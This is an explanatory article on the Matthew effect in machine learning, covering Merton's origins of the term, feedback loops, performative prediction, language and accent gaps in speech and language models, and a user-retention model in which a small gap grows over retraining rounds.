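# The Matthew effect in machine learning: how unequal data can compound after a model is deployed

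## What the Matthew effect is and how it applies to machine learning

The Matthew effect is the tendency of those who start with more to gain more, so that an initial gap persists or widens. Sociologists first used the term to describe how scientists receive credit, and researchers have since applied it to education, welfare policy and ageing. In machine learning, it refers to a suspected feedback loop between a system and its users. If a speech recogniser mistranscribes speakers with a certain accent, some of them may stop using it. Its developers then have fewer recordings of that accent when they build the next version, which may mistranscribe those speakers even more often. Any of these steps might not happen, and much of the research covers one step at a time.

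### Credit in science

Robert K. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. This happened mainly when people of unequal reputation wrote a paper together or made the same discovery independently. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that "unto every one that hath shall be given", while from the one who has not "shall be taken away even that which he hath". He later wrote that Zuckerman should have been his co-author because the paper relied so heavily on her material.

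Merton's follow-up essay, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), includes a case that gives an idea of the size of the effect. The biologists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby published two joint papers back to back in one issue of a journal, each as senior author of one. Other scientists cited Hubby's paper about 310 times and Lewontin's about 525 times. Both men attributed the difference to Lewontin being better known among the population geneticists who read the work. But Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's gave the results of applying it, so readers may have cited Lewontin's more because they had more use for the results.

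Evidence from whole careers is also mixed, even in science, where the effect was first described. In one study cited in the same essay, chemists and biochemists became more unequal as they aged in how much they published, but not in how often others cited them.

### Persistence, widening and absolute loss

The phrase "the rich get richer" conflates three claims, all of which appear in Merton's 1968 paper. The first is only that an advantage persists. Merton describes a "ratchet effect", by which scientists who have become eminent rarely fall much below that level afterwards. The second is that the gap widens, as when some research centres attract money and students at a rate that leaves the others relatively poorer, though not necessarily poorer than they were. The third is that people with little lose even that, as in the verse from Matthew.

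Suppose two groups use a speech recogniser. In the first round, group A supplies 1,000 usable recordings and group B supplies 100. The gap between them ten rounds later depends on how each group's supply has changed.

| Claim | Change per round | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap persists | None | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10 to 1 |
| The gap widens while both gain | Both grow by 10% | 2,594 | 259 | 2,335 | 10 to 1 |
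| The poorer group loses absolutely | A grows by 10%, B shrinks by 10% | 2,594 | 35 | 2,559 | 74 to 1 |

The figures for equal growth come from a book chapter, *What Is the Matthew Effect?*, which uses them to describe two bank accounts earning the same rate of interest. The chapter calls that pattern a relative Matthew effect and reserves the word "absolute" for cases in which the poorer party loses. With equal growth, the difference more than doubles while the ratio stays the same, so whether the gap has "widened" depends on whether one measures the difference or the ratio.

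The gap in service can also shrink while the gap in data grows. Over those ten rounds, the recogniser's error rate might fall from 5 to 4 percent for group A and from 20 to 12 percent for group B, narrowing the difference from 15 to 8 percentage points. Anyone claiming a Matthew effect in machine learning therefore needs to state what is unequal and on what scale.

### Training, deployment and retraining

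A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on examples, such as recordings paired with correct transcripts. For each example a loss function gives a number that grows with the model's mistake, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring the losses down. The usual aim is the lowest average over all the training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta)$$

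Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $z_i$ is one of the $n$ examples and $\ell$ is the loss. Minimising this average loss is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or average-loss training. If the examples come from several groups, the average loss equals $\sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$, where $L_k$ is the average loss within group $k$ and $p_k$ is that group's share of the examples.

Each group's share of the examples acts as its weight in the average error. With 1,000 recordings from group A and 100 from group B, a change that prevents one error per hundred recordings in A lowers the average as long as it adds fewer than ten errors per hundred in B. The procedure can favor A without anyone intending to neglect B, because it counts every example equally and most come from A.

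This is also why the ratio in the table matters more than the difference, at least for the weights. Shares must add up to one, so a group can gain data and still lose influence over the model. If A's supply grows by 10 percent a round and B's by 5 percent, B goes from 100 recordings to 163 after ten rounds, but its share falls from about 9 percent to about 6 percent.

Deployment means putting the trained model to use. People speak to it, click on what it recommends or repay loans it helped to approve, which creates new records. Developers can then retrain the model, which means fitting it again on the new records, alone or together with the old ones. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes retraining as the usual response in practice when the data a model encounters begin to differ from its training data. Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the second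 model learns partly from the effects of the first.

### The argument in five premises

It helps to have one word for everyone who might gain or lose from this. A participant is any group of users, language community or institution (a hospital, for example) whose data train a model and who then depends on it. Participants with much usable data relative to the others are data-rich, and those with little are data-poor. The case for a Matthew effect then rests on five premises:

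1. Participants have unequal amounts of usable data at the start.
2. The model serves data-poor participants worse.
3. Worse service reduces the quantity or the quality of the data that those participants later supply.
4. Developers train the next model on those later data.
5. Nothing offsets this strongly enough to stop the gap from persisting or growing.

The following sections test these premises. Evidence for one does little to support the others. A recogniser might work badly for a group whose members keep using it because they have no alternative. Badly served users might supply more data than others if they correct its mistakes by hand. Developers break the feedback loop, whatever users do, if they train each new version on recordings they have bought and ignore the records of use.

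Part of the effect occurs even without retraining. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) study groups that grow when a model predicts them more accurately than it predicts others, and shrink when it predicts them less accurately. They prove that if developers train the model once and never change it, the group with the highest initial accuracy comes to dominate the population in the long run. Average accuracy rises as the people who were hard to predict leave, so an operator who tracks only the average could think the model has improved when it hasn't changed.

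The last premise concerns the strength of the feedback loop, which can widen a gap without widening it indefinitely. Suppose a gap of ten percentage points in error drives away enough users to add five points in the next version, those five points lead to another two and a half, and so on. The gap grows in every round but never exceeds twenty points. If each addition were at least as large as the one before, the gap would keep growing until the group had no users left.

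Merton, a sociologist, raised the same difficulty in 1988. He wrote that gaps widen until "countervailing processes" dampen them, and that "the extrapolation of local exponentials is notoriously misleading". If advantage simply compounded, Harvard, Columbia and Rockefeller University would have had nearly all the American Nobel laureates, but they had about a third. Nobody had studied such processes systematically in science, so he could only speculate about the causes. He suggested that talented young scientists may not want to stay in the shadow of their masters, that less wealthy universities can concentrate their money on a few departments, and that governments sometimes spread funds on purpose. His figures show no runaway concentration. Ten institutions received 38 percent of federal support in 1962, and ten universities received about 28 percent of federal support for academic research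 and development in 1981, though the two measures may not match exactly.

### Five feedback loops

A deployed model can affect its own later data by several routes, only some of which amount to a Matthew effect. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) classify these routes by dividing an automated decision into stages. A person comes before the system, the system records some of that person's features, the model makes a prediction, and a decision follows. Later, an outcome may appear, and the case may join the training data. A feedback loop exists when the decision changes one of the other stages for the next round. In their review of 24 papers on fairness in such systems, they found five kinds of feedback loop.

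| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Applicants from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college | Representation: the data no longer mirror the population |
| Individual | The person's actual characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's political opinion | Historical: past treatment has made people unequal |
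| Feature | The recorded measurements of the person | A borrower repays a loan and the credit score rises | Measurement: the record fits some groups less well |
| Model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan | Representation |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

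The Matthew effect consists chiefly of the sampling loop and the model loop. Both change how much data a group contributes, as the third premise requires, and they are the only loops that Pagan and colleagues link to representation bias. In a sampling loop, data are lost because people leave, while a model loop can lose data even if they stay, because the system records nothing useful about them. The definition of the model loop is also broad enough to cover a system that treats its own predictions as correct labels, although the paper's examples all concern which cases get recorded. The other loops can harm people badly without leaving anyone short of data. For example, a high interest rate can push a borrower into default, but the lender still gets a complete record of the loan.

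Their example of a sampling loop is the voice assistant. Testers had observed that Amazon's Alexa and Google Home worked worse for non-native speakers. Pagan and colleagues say that those speakers could then give up, leaving the makers with recordings mainly from native speakers and a worse second model. The makers may not notice the change, because the people with complaints are no longer in the data.

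To see how the loops behave, they simulated a platform that decides whether to recommend a single item to each of 1,000 users. One group had a mean interest in the item of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other had a mean of 0.3. In the sampling version, users who did not get the recommendation left and were replaced by newcomers. The less interested group fell from 504 members to 89 after 10,000 steps and then stayed there, so the gap stopped growing. The two groups had begun with almost equal numbers and equal amounts of training data. The loop therefore created a gap in data from a difference in interest, which differs slightly from compounding an initial shortage.

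The model loop had a milder effect, which was to delay accurate predictions for one group. The model started with no knowledge of users and could learn only from those to whom it had recommended the item. Its error soon approached zero for the more interested group. For the other group, the error stayed high for much longer, but it also approached zero eventually because measurement noise occasionally led the system to recommend the item to those users and learn from them. Finding a feedback loop in a system is not enough to tell whether it will increase or reduce bias. In a further run, the system began by underestimating one group's interest, and a feature loop corrected the estimate using records of what the group's members clicked on.

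### Preferential attachment and performative prediction

Preferential attachment, a model of how networks grow, is easy to confuse with the Matthew effect in machine learning. In this model, new members link to existing ones with a probability proportional to the number of links each already has, so a web page with 100 links is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a page with 10. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert named the process in 1999, and the historian of science Derek de Solla Price had described much the same thing in 1976 as "cumulative advantage".

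In the basic version, no page loses links. The expected numbers of links grow in proportion, so the ratio between two pages tends to hold while the difference widens, as with the bank accounts. A page attracts new links because of how many it already has, regardless of its quality. In the machine-learning argument, the advantage depends on a model, so it compounds only if more data produces better predictions and better predictions keep people supplying data.

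A single system can contain both processes. In the platform simulated by Pagan and colleagues, the probability that a new user belonged to a group equaled that group's current share of users, on the theory that people attract others like themselves. This rule, a case of preferential attachment, would have kept the shares constant on average if members of both groups had left at the same rate. Because one group's members left at a higher rate, its share of users fell, and the rule then reduced its share of new users too.

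The loop belongs to a wider category that Perdomo and colleagues call performative prediction, in which predictions influence what they predict. For example, a bank's estimate that a borrower is high risk leads to a high interest rate, and so to default. A prediction can also make itself false. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*, gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) treats the loops in the table above as mechanisms that produce performative prediction. It also separates changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. This distinction matters for the Matthew effect too, because a falling share of recordings from some group is not evidence of a loop until other reasons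 for the fall have been ruled out.

The formal theory replaces the fixed distribution of ordinary machine learning with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, meaning the data that result from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes the process as two alternating steps, in which developers optimise the model and deployment then shifts the data. Repeated retraining becomes

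$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

so that each model has the lowest expected loss on the data that its predecessor brought about. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this sequence settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data can move when the parameters change, $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a "performatively stable" model, one that is already the best fit to the data it produces.

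This kind of stability does not protect participants who have little data. A speech recogniser that had lost all its non-native speakers could be stable, because it would fit the remaining users as well as possible and no new recording would give its makers a reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers. Researchers call a growing gap between groups disparity amplification, and the convergence theorem does not establish whether it happens as the model approaches a stable point.

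The basic theory also leaves out history, because under a distribution map the same model always produces the same data. When a feedback loop changes group sizes, the data depend on earlier rounds too. If a group of 100 users loses a tenth of its members in every round, an unchanged model will have 100 users from that group in the first round, 90 in the second and 81 in the third. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) accounts for this by making each round's distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model: $d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is a fixed transition rule.

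Memory, meaning that new data depend partly on old data, can keep a feedback loop from dying out. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the data consist of a single number $d$, the best model $\theta$ equals that number, and deployment changes the data to $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$. Because retraining sets $\theta$ equal to $d$, the new value is $1 + 2\varepsilon d$, and each change in the model is $2\varepsilon$ times the previous one. Retraining therefore settles only if $\varepsilon$ is below one half. Without the memory term $\varepsilon d$, retraining settles for any $\varepsilon$ below one. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, successive changes shrink by 40 percent a round without memory and grow by 20 percent a round with it.

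Saig and Rosenfeld treat the Matthew-like loop as stateful in this sense. In their setup, each group's data stay the same, and only the groups' shares of the population change, depending on how accurately the current model predicts each group. One group may come to make up the whole population, or several may coexist, depending on the groups, the training method and the starting shares.

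## Why a shared model serves data-poor groups worse

The second premise in the case for a Matthew effect is that a shared model serves data-poor participants worse. This can happen in a single round of training, before any user has reacted to the model. The two main causes are that a small group has little weight in the average error that training minimises, and that it supplies few examples for learning its pattern.

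### Average risk and worst-group risk

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the population as a mixture of $K$ groups. Group $k$ makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the population, and its members' examples follow a distribution $P_k$, so an example from a random user follows $P = \sum_k \alpha_k P_k$. A group's risk is the loss that its members can expect from the model:

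$$R_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim P_k}\,\ell(\theta;Z)$$

The average risk and the worst-group risk summarise these numbers in different ways:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k R_k(\theta), \qquad R_{\max}(\theta)=\max_k R_k(\theta)$$

Representation disparity means that the average loss $R$ is low but the highest group loss $R_{\max}$ is high, and the group with that loss is a small share of users. For example, a speech recogniser that gets 40 percent of words wrong for one user in twenty and 5 percent wrong for everyone else has an average error below 7 percent.

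Average-loss training minimizes only the loss averaged over all users, and developers often cannot compute the loss for each group. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that developers know neither who belongs to which group nor how large the groups are, since many online services don't ask users for demographic information.

### Little weight in the average

Hashimoto and colleagues use an example that one can solve by hand. The model is a single number $\theta$, every member of group A is at $-1$, every member of group B is at $+1$, and the loss is the squared distance between a user and $\theta$. It resembles a thermostat with one setting for two groups of people who like different temperatures. If A makes up 90 percent of the users and B 10 percent, the average loss is

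$$0.9\,(\theta+1)^2 + 0.1\,(\theta-1)^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta=-0.8$. Members of A then have a loss of $0.2^2=0.04$ and members of B a loss of $1.8^2=3.24$, which is 81 times as much. At $\theta=0$ both groups would have a loss of 1, but the average would rise from 0.36 to 1, so average-loss training never chooses that setting.

| B's share | Best $\theta$ | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
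|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 1% | −0.98 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |

The average loss falls as B gets smaller, although B's own loss rises.

The choice of loss function also matters. With shares of 51 and 49 percent, the best $\theta$ under squared loss is $-0.02$, which treats the groups almost equally. If the loss is absolute distance, the best $\theta$ is the median user's position, which is $-1$ whenever A has a majority. Group A then has no loss and B has the largest possible loss. Hashimoto and colleagues devised the example mainly to study how the shares change over many rounds.

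The groups conflict here only because the model has one number for both. A model that could tell the groups apart and had a number for each would fit both perfectly, whatever their shares. The conflict should therefore be weaker in larger models, and there is some evidence for that in language models. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments for *ATLAS*, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Adding languages to the training mixture made a model worse at each language, a pattern known as the curse of multilinguality, but the penalty was smaller in larger models.

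### Too few examples to learn from

A group can also do badly when its weight in the average is not the problem. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, give an example in which two groups share most of a pattern but differ by a constant. House prices in two cities might rise by the same amount per room, for instance, but start from different levels. The model estimates the shared part from everyone's data and a separate constant for each group. The expected squared error for group $g$ is

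$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n_g}+O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is noise that no model can remove, $n_g$ is the number of examples from the group, $n$ is the total number of examples and $d$ is the number of shared features. The term $1/n_g$ is the cost of estimating the group's own constant. It adds 0.1 percent to the unavoidable error of a group with 1,000 examples and 10 percent to that of a group with 10. The larger group doesn't pull the smaller one's constant towards its own, so the whole difference comes from scarcity.

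For other kinds of model, Rolf and colleagues propose an approximate law with the same structure:

$$R_g \approx a_g\,n_g^{-p} + b_g\,n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks as the group's own data grows, the second shrinks as the total amount of data grows, and the third is error that no amount of data removes. They fitted versions of this law to five datasets and found that the relative importance of the terms varied greatly. When the task was to sort pictures by whether their subject moves by air or on land, a group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples came from that group. When the task was to predict book ratings from reviews, the total number of examples mattered more.

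The fitted exponents also suggest how much more data a group would need to catch up. For pictures of animals, $p$ was 0.47, so halving the first term would take about four times as many examples. For skin lesions in patients aged 55 and over, $p$ was 0.20, so it would take 32 times as many. Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of values would fit the data about as well.

These diminishing returns mean that an extra hundred examples usually help a small group more than a large one. Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, the training set that minimizes average error includes small groups at more than their share of the population. With $p=1$, a group that makes up 10 percent of the population should supply 25 percent of the examples. A developer who cares only about average error therefore has a reason to collect extra data from small groups, but one who relies on usage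 records gets whatever proportions the users supply.

The two causes have different remedies. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would reduce the estimation error for both cities but leave the thermostat at $-0.8$. Counting each member of group B nine times would move the thermostat to 0. It would help a city with ten recorded sales much less, because the model would still have only ten sales to learn from, and any oddities in them would also count nine times. Rolf and colleagues found that such reweighting helped most when one group was nearly absent from the training data, and that it helped less than a well-chosen mix of examples did. On the book ratings, it increased the errors.

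### Small groups served well and large groups served badly

A small share of the training data does little harm if the group's pattern matches everyone else's. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further after some initial training) on a fixed number of examples, varying one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. A model that looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether all the fine-tuning images came from older patients or none did. But a model that classified skin lesions was almost 10 percent less accurate on images from one source if it had seen none from that source during fine-tuning.

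Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation of the images. If the model already represents old and young patients' lungs in much the same way, what it learns from one group applies to the other. They prove a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only the model's last layer. But the starting models had trained on a random sample of the full dataset and had probably seen older patients before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can leave a group out altogether.

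Across the datasets, neither a group's initial accuracy nor its share of the earlier training data reliably predicted how much it gained from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. This casts doubt on the common rule of thumb that the groups a model serves worst will gain most from extra data.

A group can also have high error despite plenty of data. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split each group's expected error into bias, variance and noise. Bias here is error that arises because the type of model is too rigid to fit the group, as with the single thermostat. Variance is error from learning on one limited sample rather than another. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information it has.

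Suppose half of a hospital's patients arrive without their earlier medical records. The best possible prediction of who will die might be wrong for 5 percent of the patients with records and 15 percent of those without. Adding a million more patients of both kinds would not close that gap, but obtaining the missing records could help. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their expected errors unless it gets additional information or performs worse than the best predictor for at least one group. A high error rate in one group therefore doesn't establish representation disparity, because the group may have ample weight and many examples but still lack informative ones.

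Data from related groups can also make up for scarcity, and Longpre and colleagues measured how much it helps between languages. They trained a model on equal amounts of text in a target language and a second language, and counted how much text it needed in total to match a model trained only on the target language. If it needed exactly twice as much, both models used the same amount of target-language text, so the second language neither helped nor hurt and the transfer score is zero. A positive score means the second language helped. They measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the scores for the rest of a 38-by-38 grid.

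Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, benefited from each other's data. But the mean score was negative even for languages with the same script, at −0.23, and it was −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Urdu and Pashto had significantly negative scores with every other language in the comparison. A data-poor language can thus benefit from other languages' data, but mainly if it has a close relative with plenty of data. These scores come from models with 2 billion parameters. If interference is partly due to limited capacity, it may be weaker in the much larger models now in use.

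### Gaps between languages

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much data it has. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compared speaker numbers with online presence for 7,613 languages. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and very little online text, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large online presence for its size. About 27 percent of the languages were above the median in vitality but below the median in online presence. Vitality here combines the number of speakers with how securely a language passes between generations. According to the World Bank's post *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, and languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

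Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, estimate that Bengali has roughly 285 million speakers, between 3 and 4 percent of the world's population, but makes up less than 0.5 percent of web content. They add that common methods of dividing text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process, suit the Latin alphabet better than Bengali script. In their illustration, a five-word English error message takes 5 tokens and its Bengali translation takes 13. The model therefore learns Bengali from smaller fragments, and may learn less from the same amount of text.

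Roy and Roy offer their most striking figure, 67 English tokens for every Bengali one, only as an order of magnitude. It divides the amount of English text in one collection by the amount of Bengali text in another. Their paper compiles other people's data and doesn't test any models or users.

Part of the shortage comes from limited and expensive internet access, so some groups would supply little data even to a model that served them perfectly. In rural Bangladesh, only 36.5 percent of people use the internet, compared with 71.4 percent in the cities. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026), in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, report that 5 gigabytes of mobile data costs more than 15 percent of the average person's total budget in poorer countries.

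Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, tested whether a language's earlier shortage of data affects what a model can learn later. They chose 10 languages with plenty of text in a large web collection and 7 that each made up less than 0.1 percent of it. Tamil was in the low-data group even though it has more speakers (86.7 million) than Italian (66.8 million), which was in the high-data group. To ensure the knowledge was new, they had a language model invent 100 questions and answers about a fictional future, such as how people track their health in 2048. They machine-translated these and fine-tuned two models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 100 items in each language.

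In the data-rich languages, GPT-4o-mini reached about 80 percent accuracy after three passes through the items and ended above 90 percent. In the data-poor languages, it took eight passes to reach about 80 percent and ended at around that level. Knowledge also transferred unevenly between languages. After training in English, the model answered 97 percent of the questions correctly in English and 19 percent in Zulu. When Wang and colleagues taught it one answer in English and a conflicting one in Turkmen, then asked in other languages, it gave the English answer about 70 percent of the time.

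This matters for the Matthew effect because every language received the same number of new examples. A language that starts with little data may get less out of each later contribution, so equal contributions might not be enough for it to catch up. Machine translation could also explain part of the result. Wang and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back into English, but clumsy Zulu or Turkmen could still have made the items harder to learn. The test is also small, and both models are well behind current ones.

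### Gaps between accents and dialects

The standard measure of speech recognition errors is the word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. A well-known 2020 test of five commercial systems found average rates of 35 percent for Black Americans and 19 percent for white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports tests of four commercial systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest. The average rates were 20 percent for African American speakers, 15 percent for white speakers, 23 percent for Chicano speakers and 21 percent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. IBM's system had the same rate, 21 percent, for Black and white speakers. The smaller average gap between these two groups is encouraging, but the speakers and recordings differ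 from those of 2020, so it doesn't establish a trend.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap in error rates between accents had narrowed over time. They ran 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on the same eight sets of recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent, American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the best model for Vietnamese-accented speakers still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap grew back to its historical average with the latest releases. With only 16 systems per set, the test could have missed a modest decline in the other six.

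Later systems were sometimes much worse than earlier ones, and the setbacks were larger for the minority accents in all eight sets. Meta's MMS, which aimed to cover many more languages, had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues attribute such setbacks to what developers check before a release. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports considered accents at all, whereas developers tested every system on standard American English. Because these systems come from different companies, the results concern representation disparity in successive products and are not evidence that one product's users left and stopped contributing data.

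Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, compared models within the same family, which differ in fewer other ways. They used one collection of recordings in which Americans read identical prompts, so that differences in vocabulary could not explain the gaps, and a second with a range of accents. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine models. The larger of two Qwen3 models got 8.5 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 had a much smaller gap but higher error rates for both groups, at 10.3 and 9.4 percent. A Black user would be better off with the Qwen3 model despite its larger gap, though whether such users stay might also depend on how well the alternatives work for them.

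The ratio of the worst accent's error rate to the best one's fell from 2.7 in the smaller Qwen3 model to 1.8 in the larger one, but rose from 3.2 in Whisper medium to 5.3 in Whisper large. Whisper large made more errors on Indian-accented English than even Whisper small, mostly because it inserted words that nobody had said. In one case it turned a sentence about growing sea monkeys into one about going to see what happens. Whisper medium rarely inserted words on the same recordings, so a shortage of Indian-accented speech is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

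Other results do suggest that data is the main problem. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language, a larger difference than between regional accents, and names training data as the likely reason without testing it. Research on Jamaican Patois, an English-based creole, provides a more direct test. *TRIDENT* (2025), a design for emergency-call software in the Caribbean, cites researchers who compiled about 43 hours of Patois speech. They found an error rate on Patois of 89 percent for Whisper Large and 30 percent for a fine-tuned version of the smaller Whisper Medium. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 17 percent and doubling the model's size cuts it by about 16 percent. At that rate, halving the remaining errors through data alone would take about 13 times as much speech.

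The broadest recent gains in speech recognition are in the number of languages covered. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no recogniser had covered before. The system got fewer than 10 percent of characters wrong in about 90 percent of the languages with at least 10 hours of transcribed speech. Another 549 languages had less than 10 hours. In Metzger and colleagues' tests, however, the same system was 15 points worse than an earlier one on unscripted English with a Korean accent.

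## How users who leave can make a small gap grow

The third premise in the case for a Matthew effect is that people who get worse service later supply less data. The simplest way this can happen is that they stop using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues built a model, small enough to work through by hand, that combines this idea with the fourth premise, that developers retrain on data from whoever remains. In that model, disparity amplification can occur even between two groups that start with equal numbers and equal service.

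### The retention model

In each round, users meet the current model and experience its errors, and some of them leave. A retention function $\nu$ gives the fraction of a group who stay. It depends only on the group's risk $R_k$, or expected loss, and falls as that risk rises. A fixed number of newcomers $b_k$ then joins, however good or bad the model is. If $\lambda_k$ is the group's expected size, the next round's size is

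$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\right) + b_k$$

A group of 2,000 that keeps 60 percent of its members and gains 1,000 newcomers has 2,200 members in the next round. If it keeps 40 percent, it has 1,800. Developers then train a new model to minimize average loss across the current users, and the cycle repeats.

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, redrew the model of user departures as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The graph shows that the deployed model's errors change the mix of groups but not the kind of data each group's members produce. It also makes it easier to see where someone could intervene, for example by recruiting more newcomers from one group. The researchers ran no experiments on this graph.

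The behaviour of such a system depends on its fixed points, which are sets of group sizes at which as many people join each group as leave it. The group sizes then stay the same, and so does the model when it is retrained. A fixed point is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Numbers of users always fluctuate a little, so a system that starts at an unstable fixed point will not stay there, even if that point treats every group equally.

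### Two groups that drift apart

In the single-thermostat example, group A is at $-1$, group B is at $+1$ and the loss is squared distance. Hashimoto and colleagues use the retention function $e^{-R}$, under which everyone stays at a loss of 0, about 37 percent stay at a loss of 1 and about 2 percent stay at a loss of 4. They find that the equal state is unstable and that, at the only other fixed points, the model fits one group perfectly without regard to the other. Their paper contains the stability test but not the other calculations for this example, which come from working through its rule.

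With equal groups, the best setting is $\theta=0$, which gives both groups a loss of 1. In each round, 63 percent of each group's members leave, so each group's size settles at about $1.58b$, where departures equal the $b$ newcomers.

Suppose A is now 1 percent larger than this and B 1 percent smaller. Retraining moves $\theta$ to $-0.01$, which lowers A's loss by about 2 percent and raises B's by the same amount. A then has about 3 percent more survivors than before, 1 percent from its larger size and 2 percent from its better retention. Survivors make up a fraction $1/e$ of the group and the number of newcomers hasn't changed, so the imbalance grows from 1 percent to $3/e$, or about 1.10 percent. It grows by about a tenth every round and doubles in about seven rounds.

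The table follows a larger initial gap, with A at 55 percent of users and 1,000 newcomers per group per round.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | A's share | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,740 | 1,424 | 55% | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2,157 | 1,287 | 63% | 0.56 | 1.57 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3,675 | 1,118 | 77% | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| 30 | 7,875 | 1,050 | 88% | 0.06 | 3.11 | 0.42 |

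Group B shrinks by about a quarter over these 30 rounds but never falls below 1,000 members, because newcomers keep arriving. The groups' shares change mostly because A grows, eventually losing almost nobody. B's service still gets much worse, and by round 30 only about 4 percent of its members stay for another round.

Over the same period, the average loss falls by more than half and the total number of users nearly triples. Creager and colleagues point out that disparity amplification can improve overall accuracy, because the badly served group counts for less and less in the average. An operator would notice the problem only by measuring errors or departures by group.

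### When the equal state is unstable

Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test for $K$ groups that have the same size and the same risk $R$. Such a fixed point is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}$$

The left side measures how much a change in the groups' shares alters their losses. Each entry of $\nabla L$ is the rate at which one group's loss changes as the parameters move. $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and the greater it is, the less the model moves when the mix of users changes. The symbol $\rho_{\max}$ stands for the largest eigenvalue, which here is the greatest factor by which the matrix can magnify a disturbance.

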